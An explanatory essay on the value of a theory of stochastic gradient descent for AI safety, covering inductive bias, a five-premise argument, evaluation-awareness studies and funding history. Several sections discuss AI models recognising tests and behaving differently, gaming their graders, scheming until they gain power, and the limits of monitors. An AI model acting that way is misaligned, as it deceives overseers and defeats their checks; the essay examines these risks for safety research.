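# The value of a fundamental theory of stochastic gradient descent for AI safety

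## How gradient descent trains a network, and what a theory of it would explain

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the method used to train nearly every modern neural network, including the language models in today's chat systems. It starts from a network with random settings and adjusts them a little at a time, each time to reduce the network's error on a small random sample of examples. Engineers know the procedure exactly, but nobody can yet explain in general why it arrives at one network rather than another that fits the same examples equally well. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, think this question deserves study even without a planned application. Others think the same effort would do more good in work that leads directly to safer systems.

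### The loss, the gradient and the update

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four ingredients that define a training run: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The objective is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. For a language model, which predicts the next word or word-fragment of a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls.

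The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry records how fast the loss rises when that parameter goes up slightly, so moving every parameter against its entry lowers the loss, provided the move is small. That gives the learning rule:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Gradient descent repeats the update w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of parameters, η is the step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss at w. Computing the gradient over an entire dataset would be slow, so practitioners draw a random batch of examples at each step and use the gradient on that batch. The batch gradient points only roughly in the same direction as the full gradient, and this noise is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Variants such as Adam, a common choice for language models, rescale each parameter's step according to past gradients.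 The term SGD often includes these variants.

Suppose every possible setting of the parameters is a point on a map, and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground. This surface is the loss landscape, and training is a walk downhill on it from a random starting point, the initialisation. Neural networks have landscapes with many low places, and different routes down can end in different ones. If the landscape were a bowl with a single lowest point, the starting point and the details of the rule would affect only how long the walk took. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the success of deep learning has encouraged researchers to think in terms of the bowl, and to judge training methods mainly by speed.

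Developers train a language model in stages, all of which use gradient updates. Pretraining computes these updates from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most current methods for making models behave well amount to changing the data that determine the updates. These methods therefore change the inside of the network only indirectly.

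### A model with two weights

Suppose a model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 from two input numbers, x1 and x2, and we train it on a single example with input (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Its prediction on that input is w1 + w2, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(w1 + w2 − 2)². The loss is zero for every pair of weights that sums to 2, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3), so the loss landscape is a straight trough whose floor is the line w1 + w2 = 2.

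Raising either weight slightly has the same effect on the prediction, so both entries of the gradient equal w1 + w2 − 2. In a run that starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.25, the first prediction is 0 and the error is −2. The gradient is then (−2, −2), and the rule adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to each weight. The error is now −1, and every further step halves it. A run from (1, −1) has the same errors, because those weights also sum to 0, but it passes through different weights.

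| Step | Weights, starting at (0, 0) | Weights, starting at (1, −1) | Prediction on (1, 1), both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.75, −0.25) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0.875, 0.875) | (1.875, −0.125) | 1.75 |
| Limit | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |

Each step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference w1 − w2 stays at 0 in the first run and at 2 in the second. Both runs approach zero loss. On the input (1, 0), which was absent from training, the first trained model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2, and both predictions are consistent with the training data.

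The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than examples. As *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, each example's gradient is a multiple of that example's input, so no step can move the weights in a direction at right angles to all the inputs. When training reaches zero loss, it therefore ends at the zero-loss weights nearest to its starting point. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) states this as a theorem for a small enough fixed step size. In the example, the squared weights sum to 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0).

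Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In this example, it came from the starting point and the update rule together. A rule that moved w1 three times as fast as w2 would go from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) and predict 1.5 on the new input.

Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs outside its training data, and much depends on where those inputs come from. Suppose the source of the data only produces pairs of equal numbers. Then both models answer 6 on (3, 3) and 20 on (10, 10), and both pass every test drawn from that source. Separating them takes an input such as (1, 0). Levine (2026) argues in *Math for AI Safety* that two internal mechanisms in a large network can likewise agree on everything that resembles the training data and disagree elsewhere, and that held-out data from the same source cannot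 tell them apart. The standard example is an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right, which is not the same as reaching the coin when the coin is somewhere else.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take alignment to be the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Developers can check this only on the inputs they think to try. A widely used system receives many others, and its behaviour on those depends on whichever solution training happened to reach. The worst case is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to keep or gain the power to pursue other goals later.

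### How much of this carries over to large networks

Large networks can fit the same data in many ways. Levine cites experiments in which they reached zero training error on labels that the experimenters had replaced with pure noise. The ability to fit training data therefore cannot by itself explain why a network predicts well on new data.

The update rule also affects which network training produces. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network in sequence on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset. They compared plain SGD, a variant of Adam, and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks and held their internal representations in fewer dimensions, even from an identical starting point. They present this as closer to a thought experiment than a methodological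 result. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) is nearer to the two-weight case, because in its experiments on financial time series the choice of optimiser determined which function the network computed even though the models' test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

The starting point seems to matter less than the example suggests, at least on broad measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds per size. Each seed fixed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Most runs trained similarly, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used a finer measure, the difference between the probabilities that models with different seeds give to each next word. After a brief uniform phase, the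 models quickly became more alike, then diverged. Larger models then slowly converged again, faster with increasing size, while the smaller ones never did.

This is some reassurance that differences between seeds shrink as networks get larger. But the evidence is mostly about ordinary text, and the two-weight models also agreed on ordinary inputs. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which networks close to the threshold of acquiring an ability fall into clusters that generalise differently, and the seed determines which cluster a network falls into. Fine-tuning may also resemble the hand-worked example more closely than pretraining does. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning happens in a nearly linear regime, where a network's output responds to small changes in its parameters roughly as the two-weight model's does. In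 fine-tuning, the starting point is the pretrained network.

### What a theory of training would predict

A theory of training would derive the result of training from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. The results that matter for safety are which solution a run reaches, when a given ability or habit appears during the run, and what internal structure implements it.

Levine poses a one-dimensional version of the coin game as an open problem. A two-layer network is trained to imitate good play, with the coin in a random place in a small fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over the random starting weights, that the trained network will head right when the coin is elsewhere. For linear models, a theorem shows that the outcome depends on how the input is encoded and not on the starting weights. The starting weights decided the outcome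 in the earlier two-weight example because it used a different type of loss. The coin problem uses a classification loss, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) recounts that, for losses of that type, gradient descent on a linear model heads in a fixed direction, the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. For nonlinear networks of finite width, the coin problem is open even when the hidden layer has two neurons and even when ε is zero.

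A language model is a very long way from that. Simon and colleagues nonetheless believe that a theory is emerging, a kind of mechanics that predicts coarse averages of training, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response, calls their paper more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment, and says the independent AI safety community has given up on such a theory, except for three or four research groups. One remaining candidate is singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematics of models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

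Biderman and colleagues propose to measure progress by what a theory lets researchers do. They want researchers to be able to predict a property of a model before its training run finishes, then to redirect a run that is heading toward a bad outcome, and eventually to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. They caution that a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything.

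Scaling laws are curves of that sort, and they forecast a larger network's final loss from its size and computing budget. The forecasts are accurate enough that laboratories plan training runs around them, and some researchers have extended them to benchmark scores. But the loss is a single number, and it is the same for (1, 1) and (2, 0). Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare scaling to an industrial chemistry in which engineers hit their target but don't know the product's exact properties until they have made it.

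In behavioural testing, testers run the trained model on chosen inputs and record what it does. This gives direct evidence of how the model behaves on those inputs, but testers have to assume that it behaves similarly on others.

Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network by finding the internal parts that carry out a computation and testing them by intervention, can do better here. Anyone can tell from the weights (2, 0) that the model ignores its second input, but not why the run ended there or whether the next run will. Biderman and colleagues describe a case where not knowing the training history misled people. Neurons that respond to a single class of input looked like a promising way to understand what a network was doing, until later work found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training. Simon and colleagues expect the two kinds of work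 to support each other, with interpretability as the biology of deep learning and the theory of training as its physics.

### Directed and undirected research

A theory of impact is a chain of steps, stated in advance, by which a piece of research would reduce risk, though any of the steps may fail. Directed research is work that people choose because it has a theory of impact. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gives an example in its research guide's section on probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. Researchers would assemble several different datasets in which a model lies, train a probe on a few of them, and test whether the probe still detects lying in the rest. If it does, a developer could run it on a model in use and inspect whatever it flags.

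Researchers choose undirected research for what it would explain, with no particular application planned. One example is Marius Hobbhahn's agenda *Science of Deep Learning*, written for an AI safety audience. It proposes taking a phenomenon in deep learning, stating a hypothesis precisely enough that two people could agree on an experiment to test it, and refining the hypothesis until there is little doubt whether it is true. The subject might be a single neuron, a circuit or the course of training. Hobbhahn believes that progress on alignment needs this understanding, but he concedes that there is "not one clear goal" by which to judge the work.

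The distinction concerns why someone picks a project, so the same experiment can fall on either side. Two people might study how batch size affects the solution that training reaches, one because the effect is puzzling and the other because they hope to make scheming less likely. Funders do not always require the second kind of reason. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, the call for proposals that goes with the guide, lists the theoretical study of inductive biases alongside the estimation of rare misbehaviour. The guide requires applicants who want to use toy models to study an unexplained phenomenon in language models to name the phenomenon and say why it is important to understand, but it does not require them to produce a tool.

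## The argument for studying training without a planned application

To justify undirected research on training as a contribution to AI safety, a researcher has to defend roughly five premises.

1. The AI systems that could do catastrophic harm will be neural networks trained by gradient methods.
2. Testing a model's behaviour cannot by itself rule out the failures that matter most.
3. Knowing how training selects a solution would let developers predict those failures, redirect a run that is heading toward one, or design training so that they do not arise.
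4. Researchers will reach this knowledge more surely by following tractable questions than by aiming at an application.
5. The knowledge will come in time, and it will help safety more than it speeds up the development of more capable systems.

If true, premises 1 to 3 make knowledge of training valuable, but they support work with a planned application just as well as work without one. Someone who accepts them but rejects premise 4 should study training with a particular safety use in mind. Premises 4 and 5 depend on the record of past research and the pace of AI development, so they need different evidence from the first three.

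Much of the case for this work comes from Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 post *Science of Deep Learning* and its follow-up. Hobbhahn now heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming.

### Will the dangerous systems be gradient-trained networks?

Nobody can experiment on AI systems that do not exist yet, so researchers trying to make them safe have to assume something about what they will be like. Hobbhahn roughly orders research agendas by how much they assume, from least to most.

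| Research agenda | What it assumes about future AI |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents | It has goals and acts rationally |
| Selection theorems | Some fundamental principle of selection shaped it |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, and heuristic arguments | It has an internal model that people can interpret, given the right training or tools |
| Science of deep learning | It is a neural network, or several combined, trained with SGD or a variant |
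| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | It is a deep learning system that human feedback can fine-tune into behaving well |
| Mechanistic interpretability of transformers | It is a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, and understanding its mechanisms is the key to aligning it |

Agendas near the top are less likely to become irrelevant, while those near the bottom give researchers more to work with. Hobbhahn chose the middle because he expected deep learning to last at least another decade and to be powerful enough to produce dangerous systems. He had no strong belief that RLHF or similar methods would be enough for alignment.

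*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* uses the same trade-off to argue against agent foundations. The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a jump in capabilities after which the methods that kept weaker systems aligned stop working. Agent foundations researchers assume very little, hoping their results will apply to whatever comes after the jump. The post argues that they have largely failed to make progress because they assume so little, since it is hard to align a system without knowing how it works. Researchers can instead study existing networks to look for general regularities in how neural networks learn, which would also outlast the jump, provided that they exist and the new system is still a neural network.

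One of the post's examples is the quantization model of neural scaling, a hypothesis that networks learn a sequence of discrete skills, with the most useful ones first. If general intelligence had a small and simple core, training should find it early, so a sudden jump late in training would be unlikely. This conclusion seems hard to reach from the theory of idealised agents. But it is weak, because the post treats the model as an unconfirmed hypothesis and the usefulness of a skill depends on the training data. A skill that hardly helps with predicting text might help a lot once developers switch to reinforcement learning on long tasks. The post also concedes that the science of deep learning cannot help decide what goals an ideal AI should have.

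A commenter on the post makes a serious objection to premise 1. Even if the first dangerous AI is a transformer trained by gradient descent, it might write a successor that is a hand-coded search program, or one that learns by the update rule of the human brain. Human values would have to survive that transition too, and the commenter thinks preventing the transition would be as hard as stopping AI progress today. The possibility of an AI writing its successor is less remote than when Hobbhahn wrote his posts. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

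One reply is to narrow the premise to the claim that gradient training will produce one particular system. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) focuses on the First Automated Researcher, an AI that can keep improving AI without any humans who deeply understand the advances, and on a scale that humans can no longer supervise. If gradient training produces this system, it also determines whether the system schemes, and the system's decisions affect every later one. An honest First Automated Researcher could work on aligning its successors, but Apollo Research warns that it might still build ones that scheme if it did not understand why scheming arises. The narrower premise is probably enough for the argument, since research done now would mostly be used before AI development reaches that point.

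A separate difficulty is that "gradient methods" covers many optimisers. Many results concern the simplicity bias of SGD, its tendency to learn simpler patterns first. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which networks first learned how the averages of the classes differ, then how the features vary together, and later more complicated statistics. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser that some developers now use in place of Adam, lacks a simplicity bias that researchers had observed in SGD. Premise 1 could therefore be true while a particular theorem about SGD fails to apply to the model that safety researchers care about. To avoid this problem, they would need results that hold across optimisers, or a theory of how the optimisers differ.

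### Can testing rule out the failures that matter?

Hobbhahn supports premise 2 with a hypothetical in which researchers expect a network of a certain size to be honest, but have strong reasons to believe that one with 100 times as many parameters is deceptive. The larger model would pass every test the smaller one passes and still act on its own goals after release.

Bayes' rule shows what a passed test is worth here. The odds that a model is deceptive after it passes are the odds beforehand multiplied by

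P(pass | deceptive) / P(pass | honest).

Suppose a model has a 10% probability of being deceptive before it is tested, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a deceptive model passes the test half as often as an honest one, a pass lowers the odds to 1 to 18, or about 5%. If it passes just as often, the probability stays at 10%, and more tests of the same kind won't change it. The initial estimate then has to come from something other than behaviour on tests, possibly from knowledge of how the model was trained.

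How close the ratio is to one depends largely on whether models can recognise a test and act on it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports signs of test awareness in 1–2% of cases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a coding-style check on two later Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of an agent behaviour benchmark cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice describes these results as very tentative, and they come from one altered line in one environment.

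Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether agents respect warnings. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed its purpose, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially.

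So the simplest version of premise 2, in which models behave well under test and badly afterwards, does not fit these six models. But their results do not make testing look more reliable, because it is hard to find a fixed adjustment for a score that depends on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and none of the models is known to be a schemer like the one in Hobbhahn's example. The scores were still somewhat informative, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production.

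Better testing poses a stronger challenge to premise 2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replay past conversations with a candidate model in place of the old one and count how often it misbehaves. Because the requests are ordinary, the candidate's rate of test awareness is close to the rate in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For one of these models, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any data from its release. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts.

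This is impressive, and it needed no theory of training. The method works for misbehaviour that is frequent enough to measure and occurs in situations like past ones. If 1.3 million independent conversations contained no failures of a given kind, the usual 95% bound would exclude only rates above about one in 430,000. A scheming model waiting for a rare opportunity could misbehave far less often than that, and past conversations might not include the opportunity. The realism may not last either. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model can detect even a replay of real conversations if its simulated tool responses are inconsistent.

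Tests before public release may also come too late. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Hobbhahn says that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) moves tests of current models to second place among the organisation's research priorities, on the ground that they cannot predict what the next generation will do.

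Premise 2 therefore holds for rare, strategic failures and is much weaker for common ones. It also doesn't establish what should supplement testing. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic intends to keep several lines of argument for the safety of its models, because a model's awareness of being tested weakens the argument from its behaviour. A theory of training could supply one of these arguments, and so could mechanistic interpretability, which Hobbhahn counts as a core part of his agenda.

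### Would understanding training give developers control over it?

Biderman and colleagues give the most developed version of premise 3. They describe a sequence of three abilities (predicting, intervening and designing), each of which requires the ones before it. Their examples indicate how far researchers have got with each.

One open problem in prediction is to forecast, before a large language model is fully trained, which passages it will memorise. Partly trained versions of the model give better forecasts than fully trained smaller models, but the forecasts are still not good enough. Researchers have used intervention to study the internal representation of syntax, which language models develop suddenly. By changing when this representation developed during training, they confirmed that it caused a later improvement in grammar.

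Designing training to produce a chosen result is much harder. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match labour statistics. Using the same proportions in the training data does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. The target here is one number per profession, which anyone can check by counting pictures, whereas scheming is much harder to measure.

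Hopes for safety are nonetheless high. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the possibility of forecasting when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, or which schedule of step sizes would push it toward harmful behaviour. Developers could then intervene before paying for the run and before the model did any harm. Apollo Research has another reason to want forecasts before training. A sufficiently capable schemer would evade detection afterwards, and merely producing one might be dangerous. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* suggests that developers might one day control an AI's values and capabilities as precisely as materials scientists control the properties of a substance.

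*Meserole CIP AI Security Landscape Testimony* (Meserole, 2026) gives a good example of the prediction without explanation that Biderman and colleagues caution against. In early 2025, a group that included Hobbhahn extended the trend of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted a rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The forecast was largely right, and the group didn't need to explain how any model writes code to make it. Design can also succeed without explanation, since a developer who tries enough configurations may find one that works but not learn why.

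Relying on a trend is a problem for safety because the trend can end without warning. Hobbhahn complains that nobody understands why scaling laws hold, whether they stop somewhere, or how a given loss translates into a specific capability. A schemer that behaves well until it has enough power would fit a trend of good behaviour until then. Only an explanation of the good behaviour could distinguish the schemer from an honest model, and premise 3 requires a theory that provides one.

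It is doubtful that current theories are heading there. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* observes that they mainly describe coarse averages, and whether a model schemes may depend on details that disappear in those averages. There is some evidence that coarse descriptions are the right ones. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of networks at different sizes and stages of training in which the high-level mechanisms were consistent, although the particular neurons involved fluctuated considerably. But they also cite settings where the high-level mechanisms varied widely and behaviour in edge cases varied with them. A schemer would presumably differ from an honest model in edge cases, so this evidence is only mildly encouraging.

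Apollo Research is betting that the causes of scheming are regular enough for coarse predictions to work. In its toy example, larger models better understand how their overseers grade them, so gaming the grader earns reward in more training environments. If success in one environment makes a model more likely to try gaming in others, the behavior spreads as models grow. In a case like this, a forecaster would need to know how large the advantage from gaming is and how readily gaming transfers between environments, but not what each neuron does. Apollo Research does not claim that real systems follow this pattern.

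Another objection is that developers can already intervene without a theory. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its models show signs of misalignment and uses the results to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. In similar work, OpenAI found that reasoning about tests and oversight increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. The reply is that monitoring has the same problem as testing, because it catches only behaviour the monitors can recognise, and that it catches this behaviour only after it has started.

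A theory of scheming would face a related problem, because researchers could check its predictions only on models whose scheming they can identify. Apollo Research thinks this is possible for now, since models already reason about how to please their graders and still write much of that reasoning legibly. It expects this may stop being possible as models become more capable. Premise 3 is plausible on this evidence, but mostly as a claim about a theory that does not exist yet.

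### How undirected is Hobbhahn's agenda?

Hobbhahn is often vague about applications, but he thinks projects should directly benefit alignment whenever possible, not just be interesting. He also writes that, because current understanding is so poor, "just increasing our general understanding seems like a good start". Two of his tests of progress reflect this, since neither requires the property being studied to be dangerous. One is predicting from a network's size, data and computing budget whether it will learn some property. The other is finding, within 60 minutes, the part of a language model that deals with cars.

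But he would still rank research questions by their relevance to alignment. He sets aside why Adam differs from SGD because it relates to alignment "only very vaguely" and plenty of other people already study it. This puts him between two more extreme positions.

Some research on training is motivated purely by curiosity. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* invites newcomers to join a search for the mathematical principles behind neural networks, and a researcher who accepts could study Adam simply because its behaviour is unexplained. Other research is fully directed, such as Apollo Research's current programme. Apollo plans to measure how much a model cares about pleasing its graders, create small models in which this tendency grows during training, look for scaling laws, and then extend the results to deceptive models. These experiments are basic science, but each is part of a plan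 to forecast and prevent scheming. Hobbhahn's 2022 agenda falls between these two approaches. Researchers follow their curiosity within an area chosen for its relevance to safety, but each project does not need to have an application.

The intermediate position depends on judging relevance in advance, and the case of Adam suggests that this is difficult. In its agenda, UK AISI asks which optimisers favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and lists the effects of momentum and of the noise in SGD among the mysteries that researchers should either explain or show to be inconsequential. Pascanu and colleagues propose designing optimisers to produce solutions with desired properties. Both make Hobbhahn's reason for excluding the difference between Adam and SGD look weaker than it did in 2022, though neither proves that the difference matters for scheming. His point about neglect may still stand.

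He gives four reasons of his own for scepticism about the agenda:

- Other alignment agendas might be more promising, and he would not want everyone to work on this one.
- The main problem may not come from neural networks or the way people train them. If the core difficulty is agency itself, or specifying the right reward, this is the wrong approach.
- The subject may not be neglected enough, since people in universities and industry already work on many of its questions.
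- Progress may be too slow. Researchers have asked for a long time why neural networks generalise and what concepts they learn, and still cannot answer many basic questions.

If the problem lies in agency or reward, premise 3 may be false even if premise 1 is true. Developers might learn exactly how training produces a given set of goals and still not know which goals to ask for. The complaint about slow progress concerns premise 5, as does Hobbhahn's belief that most of these projects would help alignment more than capabilities. His worries about neglect and better alternatives would remain even if all five premises were true, because they concern whether safety researchers in particular should spend their time on this.

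## What undirected research has yielded so far

Premise 4 is that researchers are more likely to find the knowledge that safety requires by following tractable questions than by aiming at an application. Its defenders can cite other sciences, where theory has sometimes proved useful in ways nobody planned, and the theory of training itself, which already has a few results that developers use. These benefits are real, but few have clearly improved safety.

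### Steam engines and aircraft

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland compares today's AI developers with the engineers who improved steam engines by trial and error in the early 1800s. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron. According to Hoogland, it also saw a need for long-term research into the behaviour of gases. He says thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases followed two to five decades later.

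On this chronology, the practical safety measures came before thermodynamics, and fitting a valve didn't require it. The United States dealt with the same problem through directed research. In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the resolution died because members ran out of time and had almost no information about engines and boilers. The Franklin Institute of Philadelphia studied boiler explosions experimentally for the US Treasury and published its first report on them in 1836. By 1838 exploding steamboat engines had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*.

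Many boiler makers had little scientific training, so science did matter, but they probably needed the science of boilers more than thermodynamics. Engineers soon learned much about heat and the strength of engine parts, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. According to Electric Scotland, the engineer William Fairbairn saw many explosions caused by bad construction or careless management. Hoogland also credits catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden changes, with helping to explain when mechanical systems rupture, but that theory came in the twentieth century, long after safety valves.

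A defender of the analogy could reply that engineers were able to learn from a steam engine explosion because the damage was local and they could examine the wreck, whereas we might not get a second attempt with a powerful scheming model. This is a good reason to want a theory of training in advance, but steam engines are not an example of needing one, since engineers made them safer mainly by learning from accidents.

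Theory came after practice in aviation too. Early designers adjusted wings by trial and error, and the Wright brothers compiled tables of lift and drag from wind-tunnel measurements. A full theory of aerodynamics came later. Biderman and colleagues, who recount this history, credit the theory with turning flight into a predictable engineering discipline, and Simon and colleagues add that it led to better aircraft and a deeper understanding of how birds fly. Theory clearly improved the technology in this case. It presumably also prevented some crashes, but their evidence concerns prediction and design, not accidents. The Wrights' measurements were also directed research, since the brothers made them in order to build an aeroplane.

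### Studies of research funding

It is easy to pick historical examples that suit a conclusion. A few studies have instead looked at large numbers of innovations or research grants, but their findings conflict.

In the 1960s, Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* compared recent weapons systems with those used 10 to 20 years earlier and traced the improvements to many separate innovations. It classified 91% of them as technology and 9% as science, with only 0.3% coming from undirected science. But the study covered only work done since the Second World War, and Sherwin and Isenson did not dispute the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. TRACES, a rival study for the National Science Foundation, looked further back. It classed about 70% of the events behind its innovations as research without a mission, and most of those events came at least 20 years before the innovation.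 Its choice of cases may also have favoured science. Together, the studies suggest that undirected research looks very valuable over 50 years, even though it looks nearly useless over 20.

Both studies started from successes, so they left out research that led nowhere. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) started instead from 365,380 grants, almost all those awarded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2007. It linked a grant to a patent directly if the patent acknowledged the grant, and indirectly if a private-sector patent cited an article that came out of the grant. 8.4% of grants had direct links and 31% had indirect links, so most of the measurable influence on patents came through other people reading the results.

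There is no agreed definition of basic research, so Li and colleagues tried several. They counted a grant as disease-oriented if software matched its abstract to a disease in a standard medical vocabulary. Private patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. The rates for patient-oriented grants and the rest were virtually identical. Grants that the NIH had solicited, usually to direct work at a particular problem, did about as well as those on topics researchers had proposed themselves, though the solicited grants led to slightly more patents on approved drugs. Research that did not target a disease seemed to take longer to lead to drug patents, but it kept leading to them for longer.

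Two other results are about drugs that reached the market. According to *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs*, 84.9% of the $247.3 billion in NIH funding connected with drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 went to basic research on their biological targets. However, the NIH mostly funds basic research anyway, and the sample excludes drugs that failed. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* finds that applied research made up 13% of the project years behind the sampled drugs, but 31% in the projects that themselves produced patents on those drugs. Applied research may therefore have an advantage when researchers patent their own work.

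It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI safety, even if we accept the near-equality that Li and colleagues found. Premise 4 requires undirected work to do *better*, and they found little evidence that basic research has substantially more impact. The basic grants they studied were also not fully undirected. The NIH exists to improve health, so even its work on worms and yeast falls within an area that somebody chose for its relevance. This is closer to Hobbhahn's intermediate position than to research driven purely by curiosity.

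A patent citation is also a different outcome from a safety improvement. Patent applicants cite articles partly for legal reasons, so a citation doesn't show that the article was essential. Patents also mark commercial opportunities, and drug companies spend heavily on turning biology into products. AI companies have a similar incentive to use any theory that makes training cheaper, but a weaker incentive to use one that only makes a model safer. We might therefore expect undirected research on training to produce commercial uses at a good rate and safety uses more slowly.

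### What theories of training have improved

The theory of training has also produced results, which are a more direct test of undirected research than the examples of worms and boilers. One of the most useful results concerns hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before a run, such as the step size and the width of the network (the number of neurons in each layer). Developers would like to find good settings on a small, cheap network and reuse them on a large one. This ordinarily fails because the best step size changes with width.

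The two-weight model from earlier gives an idea of why. On the input (1, 1), a step size of 0.25 changed the prediction by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 times the error. If the model had 200 weights and an input of 200 ones, each weight would move just as far, and the prediction would change by 200 × 0.25 = 50 times the error. Halving the error would require a step size of 0.0025, or in general 0.5/n for n weights. The 0.5 transfers between sizes, and the 1/n corrects for width.

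Theorists have worked out such corrections for real networks by studying what happens as the width goes to infinity. They write the step size as η = η₀ × widthᶜ and look for exponents that keep training well behaved. Simon and colleagues explain that every scaling under which training neither explodes nor becomes trivial gives one of two kinds of training. In the "lazy" kind, the weights and internal representations hardly move, although their tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the "rich" kind, the network learns new features. Maximal update parametrisation (μP) is the set of scalings that gives the rich kind. When researchers trained transformers of different widths on a text dataset, the best step size fell with width under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP.

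Research on infinitely wide networks is probably the best example for premise 4. The first work, in the 1990s, only described untrained networks, and later work concentrated on the lazy limit, in which networks don't learn features. By 2022 the same line of research had given developers a way to choose training settings for large models by testing them on small ones. This saves money because developers need fewer trial runs at full size. The mathematics does not fully explain why the settings transfer as well as they do, since real networks are far from infinitely wide.

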